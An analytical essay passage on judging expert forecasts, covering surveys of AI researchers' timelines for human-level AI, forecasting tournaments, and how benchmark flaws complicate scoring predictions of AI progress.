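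Grossmann and colleagues compared the scientists' forecasts with three rules that need no knowledge of society. One used the historical average, another added random changes like those seen before, and the third extended a straight line. The scientists were significantly more accurate than all three on one of 12 measures in the first round and five in the second. Beating all three is a demanding test, because nobody could have known beforehand which rule would do best. The scientists beat the average of the three rules on three measures in the first round and seven in the second. But on polarization in the second round, the straight line had about half the scientists' error.

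The scientists were no more accurate overall than 802 members of the public who saw the same figures, though they did better on four of the 12 measures. About half of the teams relied on theory or intuition without modelling the data. In the first round, these teams did no better than the public, while the teams that used the data did better.

Teams were more accurate if a member had published on the topic or had entered a forecasting tournament before, but publishing on the topic accounted for less than 1% of the differences in accuracy. Simpler models were more accurate than complicated ones, and a team's confidence had no relation to its accuracy.

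New data helped more. Teams that entered both rounds had about a fifth less error in their October forecasts for the next six months than in their May forecasts for the same months. The year was unusual because the pandemic had just disrupted many of the trends. But people most want an expert at such times, and the experts in the first round mostly underestimated how much would change. An insider's forecast made before a major change in her field may be less useful than a simple rule applied to the latest figures.

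### Asking several people

Averaging several forecasts improves accuracy more reliably than finding the right expert. For *Predicting Experimental Results* (2016), DellaVigna and Pope asked 208 academics, mainly economists and psychologists, to predict how hard people would work at a dull task under 15 different incentives. The workers had alternately pressed the "a" and "b" keys for ten minutes. The incentives included earning money for themselves or a charity, and learning how well other people had done.

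Individual academics missed the true scores by 8% on average. The average of their forecasts missed by 5% and was more accurate than 96% of the academics. Averaging just five forecasts was much more accurate than relying on one.

This works because people's separate errors partly cancel out, while any bias they share remains. If everyone has the same bias *b*, and their individual errors are independent with a standard deviation of *σ*, the average of *n* forecasts has an expected squared error of

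*b*² + *σ*²/*n*.

Suppose engineers at a company predict launch dates six months too early on average, and their individual errors have a standard deviation of 12 months. The table shows the square root of the expected squared error.

| Forecasts averaged | Typical error |
|---|---|
| One engineer | 13.4 months |
| Five engineers | 8.0 months |
| 100 engineers | 6.1 months |
| Five engineers and five outsiders who don't share the bias | 4.8 months |

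Ten people, half of them outsiders, forecast better here than a hundred insiders would, even if the outsiders knew much less and their individual errors had a standard deviation of 20 months. The benefit would disappear if the outsiders had taken their dates from interviews with the engineers, because they would then share the engineers' bias.

DellaVigna and Pope would not have gotten more accurate forecasts by choosing the most eminent academics. Full professors were, if anything, less accurate than assistant professors. More frequently cited academics were also less accurate, although the academics had expected their most cited colleagues to be the most accurate. Having written about a particular incentive made no difference to accuracy, and PhD students did at least as well as the academics.

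Performance on a trial question was more informative. People who accurately predicted the effect of one incentive tended to do well on the others, particularly if they had no academic training. DellaVigna and Pope used this, along with signs of effort and confidence, to select a fifth of the students, and this group was 15% more accurate than the academics. An employer or journalist could similarly ask several insiders to predict an event due next month before relying on any of their forecasts for next year.

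Someone who only wants to know which of several options will work best may not need an expert. Online workers with little training in economics were much worse than the academics at predicting the scores, but they ranked the incentives just as well. The ranking from their average forecast had a correlation of 0.95 with the true ranking, compared with 0.83 for the academics.

### Results nobody else has seen

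The best argument for listening to insiders is that they know about unpublished results, which these tests mostly leave out. An engineer at an AI company may have used a model that the public won't see for six months, or know that an experiment everyone expects to work has already failed. Outsiders don't have that information, and trend lines don't reflect it.

Seeing an unreleased model helps an insider more with near-term forecasts than with distant ones, because she learns how far progress has got but much less about how fast it will continue. Suppose the best public system can do ten-hour tasks, an unreleased one can do 20-hour tasks, and the length of task that systems can do doubles every four to twelve months. An outsider who knows only about the public system would expect 160-hour tasks, four doublings away, in 16 to 48 months. The insider needs only three more doublings, so she would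 expect them in 12 to 36 months, a range a quarter narrower. For tasks of about 10,000 hours, the outsider would say 40 to 120 months and the insider 36 to 108, which is only a tenth narrower.

People can also trust their private information too much. Adam, Kuang and Xie (2025), in *Overconfidence in Private Information Explains Biases in Professional Forecasts*, attribute biases in the Survey of Professional Forecasters to this. Broer and Kohlhas, in *Forecaster (Mis-)Behavior*, found that professional forecasters revise their economic forecasts too much, which fits this explanation. An AI researcher who has just seen an impressive demonstration might likewise bring her predicted dates forward too far.

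Central banks offer a partial test, because they set the interest rates that everyone else predicts. *Forecasting for monetary policy* (2025) found no significant difference in accuracy between the Bank of England and outside forecasters, except that the Bank did better on inflation a year ahead by a measure that penalises forecasts more for being too high. But the Bank and the outside forecasters may both have assumed that interest rates would follow the path that markets expected. If so, the Bank's forecasts left out what it knew about its own plans, and we can learn little from the comparison about how useful that knowledge is.

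In 2013, the *Washington Post* columnist David Ignatius reported that the best forecasters in the Good Judgment Project had been about 30% more accurate than intelligence analysts who could read classified material. However, the two groups' opinions were pooled in different ways, which may explain part of the gap.

An AI company could test whether its unpublished results improve forecasts. Before releasing a model, it could ask staff who have used the model, staff who haven't, and outsiders with good forecasting records to predict the model's scores on tests that someone else will run. A third party would hold the forecasts until the results came in. If the staff who had used the model did better than their colleagues, the private results probably helped. If all the staff beat the outsiders by the same margin, the advantage would more likely come from general knowledge of the field. As a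 further check, the company could ask everyone about a rival's model too. The staff would have no inside information about that model, so their advantage should shrink.

Without such a test, a reader can check whether an insider's past forecasts changed before the news became public, and in the direction the news later confirmed. An insider who changes her predicted dates only after her competitors' announcements is probably relying on the same information as everyone else.

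Even real inside knowledge may not bear on the question. An engineer could learn a lot from unpublished results about how well her team's next model will score, but the team's previous launches are a better guide to when it will ship. If she forecasts progress across the whole field, her knowledge is worth combining with a trend line and forecasts from people at other companies. It adds very little to a forecast of job losses, where a better starting point is how quickly employment has changed in other occupations when new tools arrived.

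## Judging a date for human-level AI

Inside knowledge also helps little in predicting when machines will match people at nearly everything. That may be decades away, and there are no past cases to count. But AI researchers have been predicting dates for about 70 years, and the earliest of those dates have passed.

### What the founders expected

Artificial intelligence got its name from a 1955 proposal by John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, quote the proposal's central "conjecture that every aspect of learning or any other feature of intelligence" can be described so precisely that a machine could simulate it. The conjecture has no date, but the four also suggested that ten people working for two months could make "a significant advance"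 on at least one of several problems that ended up taking decades, such as getting machines to use language, form concepts and improve themselves.

In 1957 Herbert Simon, an economist and psychologist who had helped write some of the first AI programs, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, 30 years after the deadline. In his 1965 book *The Shape of Automation*, Simon wrote that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work" a man could do. He was predicting what machines would be able to do, and he expected people to keep the jobs in which they had the greatest comparative advantage. The forecast still failed, because no machine in 1985 came close to being able to do all the work people could.

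Minsky wrote in a 1967 textbook that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm". If a generation is 25 or 30 years, that forecast failed too. In a November 1970 article in *Life* magazine, the journalist Brad Darrach quoted Minsky making a more extreme forecast, that in three to eight years there would be "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being". Minsky later said that Darrach had misquoted him, so it is safer to judge him by the textbook.

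The Dartmouth forecast came from some of the best-informed people in the world on AI. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, call it wildly inaccurate but argue that it would have seemed the most reliable forecast available at the time. By any reasonable standard it deserved more trust than the warnings of Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher from outside the field, yet Dreyfus proved much closer to the truth. The paper studied only five famous cases, so it can't show how often outsiders predict better than insiders.

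The founders also seem to have been more hopeful than many of their colleagues. In 1972 the AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists, all working in or near the field, how long computers would take to reach adult human level. Müller and Bostrom report the answers as 1% for ten years, 17% for 20, 19% for 50 and 25% for more than 50. Those figures add up to 62, so they may be numbers of people rather than percentages. Either way, 29% of the reported answers were 20 years or less, and 40% were more than 50. Researchers may have been more optimistic in 1960, before the first disappointments, but nobody seems to have polled the field then.

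Collections of old predictions make the early field look more uniformly optimistic than it was. Stuart Armstrong notes in a 2012 blog post, *AI timeline predictions*, that no dated prediction in his collection from before the 1990s was for a date more than 50 years away. Many people at the time thought human-level AI was impossible, but they gave no date, so the collections leave them out.

### Ninety-five dates

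*How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) is based on Armstrong's collection of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave some kind of date for human-level AI. Armstrong turned each of these into a single year. He took the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range, and the middle answer if the source was a survey. If a forecaster dated only a partial AI or a superintelligence, he used that date unchanged.

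The dates varied widely, and gaps of 50 years between experts were common. But 34 of the 95 dates (36%) fell 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made. One explanation is that a date about 20 years away is close enough to make the work seem important, but the forecaster will have retired before anyone can check it.

The cluster doesn't have to come from bias, though. Suppose a forecaster thinks that human-level AI has a 3.4% chance of arriving in any given year. The chance that it arrives within 20 years is then 1 − 0.966²⁰, or about 50%, so she says "20 years". If it has not arrived ten years later and she has learned nothing else, she should say "20 years" again. She can keep moving the date back and still be reasoning well, at least for a while. After 50 years without success, she should start to doubt her 3.4%, because it implies only an 18% chance of such a long wait.

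Fifteen of the 95 predictions had already failed by 2012. Armstrong and Sotala found that these had placed human-level AI about as many years ahead as the rest had, and concluded that newer predictions could easily contain the same errors. The warning is fair, but the number of failures is little evidence of which way forecasters lean, because until human-level AI arrives, a prediction can only fail by being too early. If it arrives in 2040, a forecast of 2010 will have been visibly wrong for 30 years, while an equally inaccurate forecast of 2070 will have looked reasonable until then.

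### The misread column

The best-known finding of Armstrong and Sotala's 2012 paper, that experts and non-experts make similar predictions, was a mistake. If correct, it would suggest that AI researchers know nothing useful about when human-level AI will arrive. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published spreadsheet did not divide people into experts and non-experts.

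It did have a column headed "expert authority", one of eight labels for how a forecaster had arrived at a date. Others included "causal model" and "outside view". The "expert authority" label seems to have marked dates that rested on an expert's unexplained judgment, whether the expert was the forecaster or someone the forecaster relied on. It applied to 62 predictions and not to the other 33, and the paper gives the same numbers for experts and non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that the finding rested on an error.

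The paper had therefore mostly compared dates given without reasons to dates given with them. An AI researcher who explained her forecast could count as a non-expert, and a journalist who repeated a researcher's forecast could count as an expert. Ben Goertzel and Marcus Hutter, who both work on AGI, were classed as non-experts, while Darrach, the *Life* journalist, was classed as an expert. The inventor Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks were in both groups because each had made several predictions.

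Grace found only about ten entries that were obviously in the wrong group, so the label was related to expertise. But it matched expertise too loosely to support a conclusion about experts, and by then the claim had spread, with Armstrong and colleagues repeating it in 2014. The error does not affect the finding that predictions cluster at 16 to 25 years, which is based on all 95 predictions together.

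Armstrong then sorted the predictions again, this time by what the forecasters did for a living.

| Forecasters | Predicted AI in 10 to 25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

AGI researchers were twice as likely as other AI researchers to give a date 10 to 25 years away, and much less likely to give one more than 75 years away.

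Armstrong warned that the data were very sparse. The smallest groups that would produce these percentages have 13, 22, 15 and 8 predictions, and those numbers also reproduce the bottom row. If these are the actual group sizes, the comparison between the two kinds of researcher is 7 out of 13 against 6 out of 22. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in that direction, about one time in nine.

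A larger survey also found a modest gap. In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom asked several groups when there would be an even chance of machines that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median answer was 2040 among people who had attended AGI conferences and 2050 among the most-cited authors in AI. The AGI group also had a higher response rate (65%, against 29%) and supplied 72 of the 170 responses. The overall median was also 2040, so a reader who saw only that figure could mistake the most hopeful group's date for the view of the whole field.

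Either selection into the field or better knowledge could produce these gaps. Someone who studies general systems might notice progress that a specialist in machine translation would miss. The dates alone don't show which explanation is right.

Futurists gave dates much like those of AGI researchers, although they don't do the technical work. This might suggest that temperament affects the dates more than knowledge does. But futurists could also have taken their dates from reading AGI researchers, so the comparison doesn't settle the question either.

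### The Maes-Garreau law

In 2007 Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, coined the term "Maes-Garreau law" for the idea that people expect great inventions to arrive shortly before their own deaths. He named it after the computer scientist Pattie Maes and the writer Joel Garreau.

Armstrong and Sotala tested the law on the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy. If it were true, most of the predicted dates would fall close to the forecaster's expected death. Only 12 of the 55 (22%) fell within five years of it. An earlier version of the test found six out of 37.

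Some of those matches would happen anyway. If predicted dates were spread evenly over the 30 years before and the 30 years after each person's expected death, 17% would fall in that ten-year window. A 60-year-old who says "20 years" because everyone else does will also seem to fit the law. Armstrong thought that forecasters aged about 50 might be slightly more likely to choose a date just within their lifetimes, but he called this a very weak effect. So an insider's age is not a good reason to adjust her date.

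### Asking thousands of researchers

Surveys avoid some of the problems of collected statements, because the researchers who answer did not all seek publicity for their views. AI Impacts has run the largest series, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. It invites people who have recently published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. One of its questions is about "high-level machine intelligence", which it defines as AI that can do every task unaided, better and more cheaply than human workers.

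*Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a report on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, gives each survey's estimate of the year by which there is a 50% chance of human-level AI.

| Survey | Even chance by | Years away |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 18 |

AI Impacts published the last of these in September 2026, when the answers were more than 18 months old. They came before most of the systems people now argue about.

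*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that each researcher gives three pairs of a year and a probability. An analyst fits a curve to each person's three points and then combines the curves. Both steps involve judgment calls, so the single year, 2042, depends partly on the analyst's choices.

The people who answered may not represent the field. AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations for the 2024 survey, and about 10% got a response. After removing people it had invited by mistake, it had answers from 1,580 researchers. Staff at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts uses to build its list. These staff might give earlier dates, either because people who expect human-level AI sooner are more likely to work at those companies or because they have better information.

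### Tasks and occupations

AI Impacts also asks about the "full automation of labor", the point at which machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than people. In the 2024 survey, the even-chance date for this was 2098, which is 56 years later than for high-level machine intelligence.

A single consistent forecaster could not give these two dates. An occupation consists of tasks, so a machine that can do every task can do every occupation, and all occupations should become automatable no later than all tasks do.

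The definition covers only whether the machines could be built, not how long employers would take to adopt them. Sarma and colleagues read the question about occupations as including economic deployment, and respondents may have read it that way too. Or the word "occupation" may have reminded them of difficult cases, such as a surgeon or a kindergarten teacher, which "task" does not. According to Portfolio, the researchers who ran the survey are not sure why the gap is so wide.

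The gap was even wider in 2023, when the dates were 2047 and 2116. Forecasts also depend on how the question is asked. AI Impacts gives some people a probability and asks for the year, and gives others a year and asks for the probability. Sarma and colleagues estimate that such changes in framing shift forecasts by 10 to 15 years.

Short surveys can also hide differences in what people mean. AI Impacts points to interviews in which two AI researchers explained what they meant by machines "roughly as good as humans". Nils Nilsson meant machines that could do around 80% of jobs as well as people. Pei Wang meant machines that process information on the same principles as people, even if they behave differently and have different abilities. If each had given only a year, a reader would have assumed that both years referred to the same thing.

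A reader who sees "AI researchers expect human-level AI by 2042" needs to know which question the researchers answered, because a newspaper could have reported 2098 from the same survey with as much justification.

### What LEAP's experts expect

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which repeatedly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and the public. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports answers from April and May 2026. Its definition of AGI is a system on sale to customers that

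- outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job, and
- costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

The panel first estimated the chance that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP's panelists will agree that such a system exists. The median answer was 80% for both experts and superforecasters. Assuming this happens, they then estimated the year. The median was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

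The experts' 50% chance of AGI by 2050 assumes that the panel agrees at some point this century, which they gave an 80% chance. Multiplying the two medians gives a rough overall chance of 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, by 2050. The experts also gave a 75% chance by 2065 on the same assumption, which makes 60% overall. The overall chance therefore reaches 50% somewhere in the late 2050s, rather than in 2050.

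LEAP's experts gave a later date than AI Impacts' researchers had given over a year earlier, although LEAP's definition looks easier to meet in several ways. It leaves out physical work, allows the system to fail at a tenth of the tasks, and lets it cost more than a person. Its requirements for top-level performance and a panel's agreement make it harder to meet, and that agreement might come years after the system does. The respondents also differ, since LEAP's experts include economists and policy researchers. The later date therefore doesn't show that experts became more cautious between 2024 and 2026.

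A small poll from October 2026 produced much earlier dates. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that the news outlet Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers when a system would match a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks. About 22% said that one already existed, 24% expected it within two years and 19% in three to five years. The poll is too small, and its definition too loose, to weigh against the larger surveys, but it does suggest that a date of 2050 depends heavily on a demanding definition of human-level AI.

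In the Cybernews poll, 52% of the researchers thought AGI needed a fundamental discovery, which would make its date harder to predict. Armstrong and Sotala distinguish "grind", or progress through more work and money, from insight. People can forecast grind tolerably well, but mathematicians rarely try to say when someone will prove a famous conjecture. An insider who thinks AGI needs a new idea, and still gives a range of only three years, is claiming to predict when someone will have that idea.

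### What moving dates show

The dates in AI Impacts' surveys moved 19 years earlier between 2016 and 2024. If the 2024 answers are right, the 2016 answers were 19 years too late, whereas Simon's and Minsky's forecasts were too early.

The size of the change is more striking because waiting should have pushed the dates back. If a forecaster gives AI the same chance of arriving every year, eight years without success move the forecast date eight years later. The researchers must have seen enough progress to more than make up for the wait, so by their later judgment they had expected too little progress.

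But later answers are still opinions. The largest shift in the forecast date, from 2059 to 2047, came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and OpenAI released ChatGPT during that time. Researchers may have learned something important from it or overreacted to an impressive product. Part of the shift could also come from who answered, since AI Impacts drew on two publication venues in 2022 and six in 2023. The change in venues can't explain the further five-year shift between 2023 and 2024, because AI Impacts used six venues both times.

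LEAP can better show whether individuals change their minds because it surveys the same people more than once. In mid-2025 and again nine months later, it asked 264 experts and superforecasters to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. These changes are small and concern impact rather than dates, but they can't come from a change in who answered.

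The trend toward earlier dates is a weak reason to take off another few years for the time since December 2024, because a good forecaster would already have included any change she expected. If she knows today that she will say 2037 next year, she should say 2037 now, so her revisions should be as likely to go one way as the other. AI Impacts' dates moved earlier three times in a row, which might mean that researchers are slow to take in good results, but would also happen by chance one time in eight.

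### Why nobody can score these dates yet

Nobody can say whether 2042 or 2050 is a good forecast until much closer to the time, and even then the answer will be less clear than people expect. The researchers who gave human-level AI an even chance of arriving by the end of 2042 will get a Brier score of 0.25 whether or not it arrives by then.

The tails of a forecast can be more informative, but so far we have learned very little from them. In 2012 and 2013, the median respondent to Müller and Bostrom's survey gave a 10% chance of machines that could do most human professions by 2022. No such machine existed by then, so a 10% forecast gets a penalty of 0.01 under the Brier score, which squares the error. A 1% forecast would have had a slightly smaller penalty, and a 30% forecast a penalty of 0.09. All three forecasters could reasonably claim that the result fits what they expected.

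Surveying more AI researchers doesn't help measure their bias, because they are all forecasting the same event. The forecasts of all 1,580 researchers in the 2024 survey can be compared with only one outcome. The clinical trials that 740 investigators forecast for themselves had hundreds of outcomes, which made it possible to measure the investigators' bias.

Forecasts of smaller milestones can be checked sooner. At a 2009 conference on AGI, 21 attendees, as a group, gave a machine an even chance of being able to pass a school exam for nine-year-olds by 2030. Language models were passing much harder exams by 2023, so even a group drawn to AGI chose too late a date. More recent forecasts of test results have also tended to underestimate progress, according to Todd (2026) in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. A researcher's record on such milestones is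 better evidence than her date for human-level AI, though progress on exams may not carry over to everything else people do.

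## Judging a forecast of how fast AI systems will improve

Researchers can usually check forecasts of test scores within a few years, long before they can check a predicted date for human-level AI. The tests are benchmarks, fixed sets of problems that any AI system can attempt. Since 2021, several groups have asked people to predict the best score that any system would reach on a benchmark by a given day. Most scores have been higher than forecast, but some were lower, and faults in the tests partly explain these results.

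### An early contest on mathematics and exams

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, who studies machine learning at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts for four benchmarks from Hypermind, a crowd-forecasting platform. One was MATH, a set of math competition problems. The forecasters expected the best score to reach 12.7% by mid-2022. A model called Minerva then raised the record from about 7% to 50.3%. Progress on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams from high school to postgraduate level, was also much faster than they expected.

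Hypermind's software may have made the forecasters look more overprecise than they were. One of them, commenting on Steinhardt's *AI forecasting one year in* (2022), said the software had limited how wide a range he could enter. He thought a wider range might have included the MMLU result, but very probably not the MATH result.

For the next round, Steinhardt registered his own forecasts, which he scores in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023). The results for June 2023 fell near the middle of his ranges, slightly below his central estimate for MATH and somewhat above it for MMLU. The crowd on Metaculus did about as well. Hypermind's forecasts for MMLU were again much too low. At one point their central estimate was 72.5%, even though Steinhardt calculated that combining two existing methods would already give 74.2%.

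Two results are too few to show that an insider forecasts better than a crowd. Steinhardt also suggests that experts who register forecasts may be more accurate than those who don't. A year earlier he had thought that experts were even less accurate than Hypermind's forecasters, but he was judging them by informal conversations. An insider's written probability, given with something at stake, may deserve more trust than a casual remark.

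### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger test, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, from June to October 2022. It brought together 89 superforecasters and 80 specialists in subjects such as AI, climate and nuclear weapons, and rewarded them for accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the AI developments that later occurred.

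| What happened | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups expected too little progress. If we treat each row as a yes-or-no event and each figure as a single forecast, the specialists' Brier score is 0.58 and the superforecasters' is 0.82, both much worse than the score from always forecasting 50%.

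Some of the superforecasters' error came from overlooking a recent result. In the tournament's first stage, they gave only a 5% chance that the best MATH score in 2024 would exceed 55%, though Minerva had just reached 50%. Steinhardt thinks they hadn't accounted for Minerva, perhaps because they ran out of time. They later raised their forecasts. Part of the specialists' lead may therefore have come from knowing about a published result.

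One tournament participant commented on Steinhardt's post that he had skipped the MMLU question because he had learned GPT-4's score many months before the public did. If other insiders also skipped questions because of what they knew, the tournament's results understate how well the best-informed people could have forecast.

### The same lean on climate technology

The tournament also included questions about green technology, and here both groups expected too much.

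| Outcome in 2024 | Superforecasters' median | Specialists' median | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of a kilogram of hydrogen made with renewable electricity | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
| Carbon dioxide captured directly from the air in a year, in million tonnes | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

Hydrogen cost more than twice what the specialists had forecast. Their forecast for carbon capture was 60 times too high, and the superforecasters' was 32 times too high.

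The specialists expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology. That made them more accurate about AI but less accurate about hydrogen and carbon capture. Across all the questions whose answers were known, specialists forecasting in their own field were about as accurate as superforecasters.

The AI specialists may have known more about AI. They were different people from the climate specialists, so the climate specialists' mistakes about hydrogen are weak evidence about them. But if knowledge were the main reason the AI specialists did better, we would expect them to be better at telling which AI milestones were closest. Both groups thought the QuALITY result was the most likely and the Olympiad gold the least likely, and they differed only on the order of MATH and MMLU. The specialists mostly gave higher probabilities to everything. Because there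 were only four outcomes and progress was fast in all of them, we can't tell whether the specialists understood AI better or tended to expect progress regardless.

The AI result therefore doesn't support a general rule about insiders. Someone who concluded from MATH that specialists are too cautious, and raised their forecasts for carbon capture, would have made those forecasts less accurate, because they were already much too high.

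### What a trend line would have done

Across the 38 questions, individual specialists and superforecasters did no better than two simple rules, which were to predict no change and to extend the current trend. Educated members of the public did far worse than either group.

The median of the participants' forecasts was much more accurate than a typical participant's forecast. There is weak evidence that it beat the rule of predicting no change, but it did not beat the rule of extending the trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that these rules did well partly because many questions were about rare events that did not happen or quantities that changed slowly.

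A forecaster who assumed no change on MATH or the Olympiad would have done worse than either group. The success of the simple rules is a good reason to begin with a trend line, but it doesn't justify assuming that AI scores will stay the same.

Participants' accuracy on these short-range questions also had almost no correlation with any of their estimates of various risks by 2100. A correct forecast about the MATH benchmark is therefore little evidence that a participant is right about whether AI will cause a catastrophe.

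### A more hopeful crowd

The people who answered a survey about AI progress in 2025 expected much faster progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses forecasts from 421 people, most of whom had worked on or studied AI, usually for five years or less. Half of them expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people.

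The table compares their median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results. The last column shows how much of the expected rise took place.

| Benchmark | Score when they forecast | Forecast | Result | Share of expected rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 is a human expert's level) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 106% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 56% |
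| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 174% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 135% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 104% |

Two forecasts were almost exactly right, two were too low, and the one for SWE-bench was too high. If the forecasters had raised all five after seeing how the 2022 tournament turned out, their SWE-bench forecast would have been even further off.

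Epoch AI was puzzled that SWE-bench scores did not end up closer to 90%, and doubted that flawed problems were the reason. OpenAI later audited 138 of the test's 500 problems, ones that models often failed. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, at least 59.4% of them had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the test. A system that solved every problem correctly, without having seen what the faulty checks required, could have scored only about 84%. The forecast of 88% was above that ceiling, so it may have missed more because of the faulty checks than because progress was slow.

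In the survey, respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than those who expected it later. Their forecasts were slightly less accurate, though the difference could easily be due to chance.

The respondents were less accurate about AI's effects outside the laboratory. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to be earning a combined $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, but the figure was $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from an outdated starting figure in the survey, but Epoch AI estimates that the same reasoning from an up-to-date figure would still have given at most about $19 billion. Respondents also overestimated public worry about AI. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, and only about 0.6% did.

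Other questions depended on OpenAI's ratings of how dangerous its own models were. Respondents gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear risks, and it raised all three. A fourth question, about persuasion, had no outcome because OpenAI dropped the category. When a company's own ratings decide the outcome, forecasters are partly predicting how the company will rate its models.

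### Checking the question before scoring the expert

LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's recurring survey, has not run long enough for most of its questions to have answers. But AI systems have already reached, or come close to, some scores that its experts did not expect until later. How far off the experts were depends on the exact terms of each question.

The clearest case is LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark whose organisers collect contest problems before solutions appear online, so that models can't have memorised them. PPC Land's *New benchmark reveals AI coding limitations despite industry claims* reports that at its launch in June 2025, leading models without other tools solved none of the hard problems. In late 2025, LEAP's median expert predicted a best score of 14% on the hard problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2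 scored 33%, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The forecast is for the highest score, so the result can't fall below 33% even if models do worse on later sets of problems.

The test was too small to confirm what looks like five years of progress in a few weeks. A reader commenting on the results pointed out that the set had only 15 hard problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. Each of the four best earlier models had solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. A model able to solve 14% of such problems in the long run would solve five or more out of 15 about one time in 20. If ten such models each tried a separate set of problems, there would be about a 40% chance that at least one would solve five or more. Because the question counts only the best score, a lucky result can raise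 the answer and unlucky results don't offset it. The experts probably did expect too little progress, but five solved problems aren't enough to show that they were wrong by years.

Forecasts about FrontierMath were harder to score because the test changed. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert expected AI systems to score 75% by 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. The question covers Tiers 1 to 3 but not Tier 4, a separate set of research-level problems.

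Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, had estimated that about one problem in 20 contained an error. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that a review using AI had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. If a third of the problems in Tiers 1 to 3 had wrong answers, a perfect mathematician would have scored about 67%, and the 75% that the experts forecast would have been impossible. A score of 75% is possible on a corrected test, so whether the forecast is right could depend on which version the judges use.

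The question is about the other tiers, so results on Tier 4 don't answer it. A system that could solve nearly all of the Tier 4 problems could probably also solve more than three quarters of the easier ones, and the experts' forecast for 2030 would then look too low. But Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* discloses that OpenAI paid for the benchmark's development and has exclusive access to some of the problems, so high scores by OpenAI's models warrant some caution.

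The third question was about METR's 80% time horizon, which is the length of software task that a model completes four times out of five. Length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In April and May 2026, LEAP asked participants to predict the longest horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year. The record at the time was 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos.

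That result passed the public's forecast but not the experts' or the superforecasters', so it should not be counted as another failure for those two groups, or as a success before the year is over. The record had risen 84% of the way from 1.5 hours to 3.4 with more than seven months left. Even if horizons doubled only once a year, they would pass 3.4 hours about seven weeks after that result.

Experts have often expected more from AI than superforecasters have, but not always. On a related question, superforecasters expected a model to reach an eight-hour horizon by 2028, while the Forecasting Research Institute gives the experts' median as 2030.

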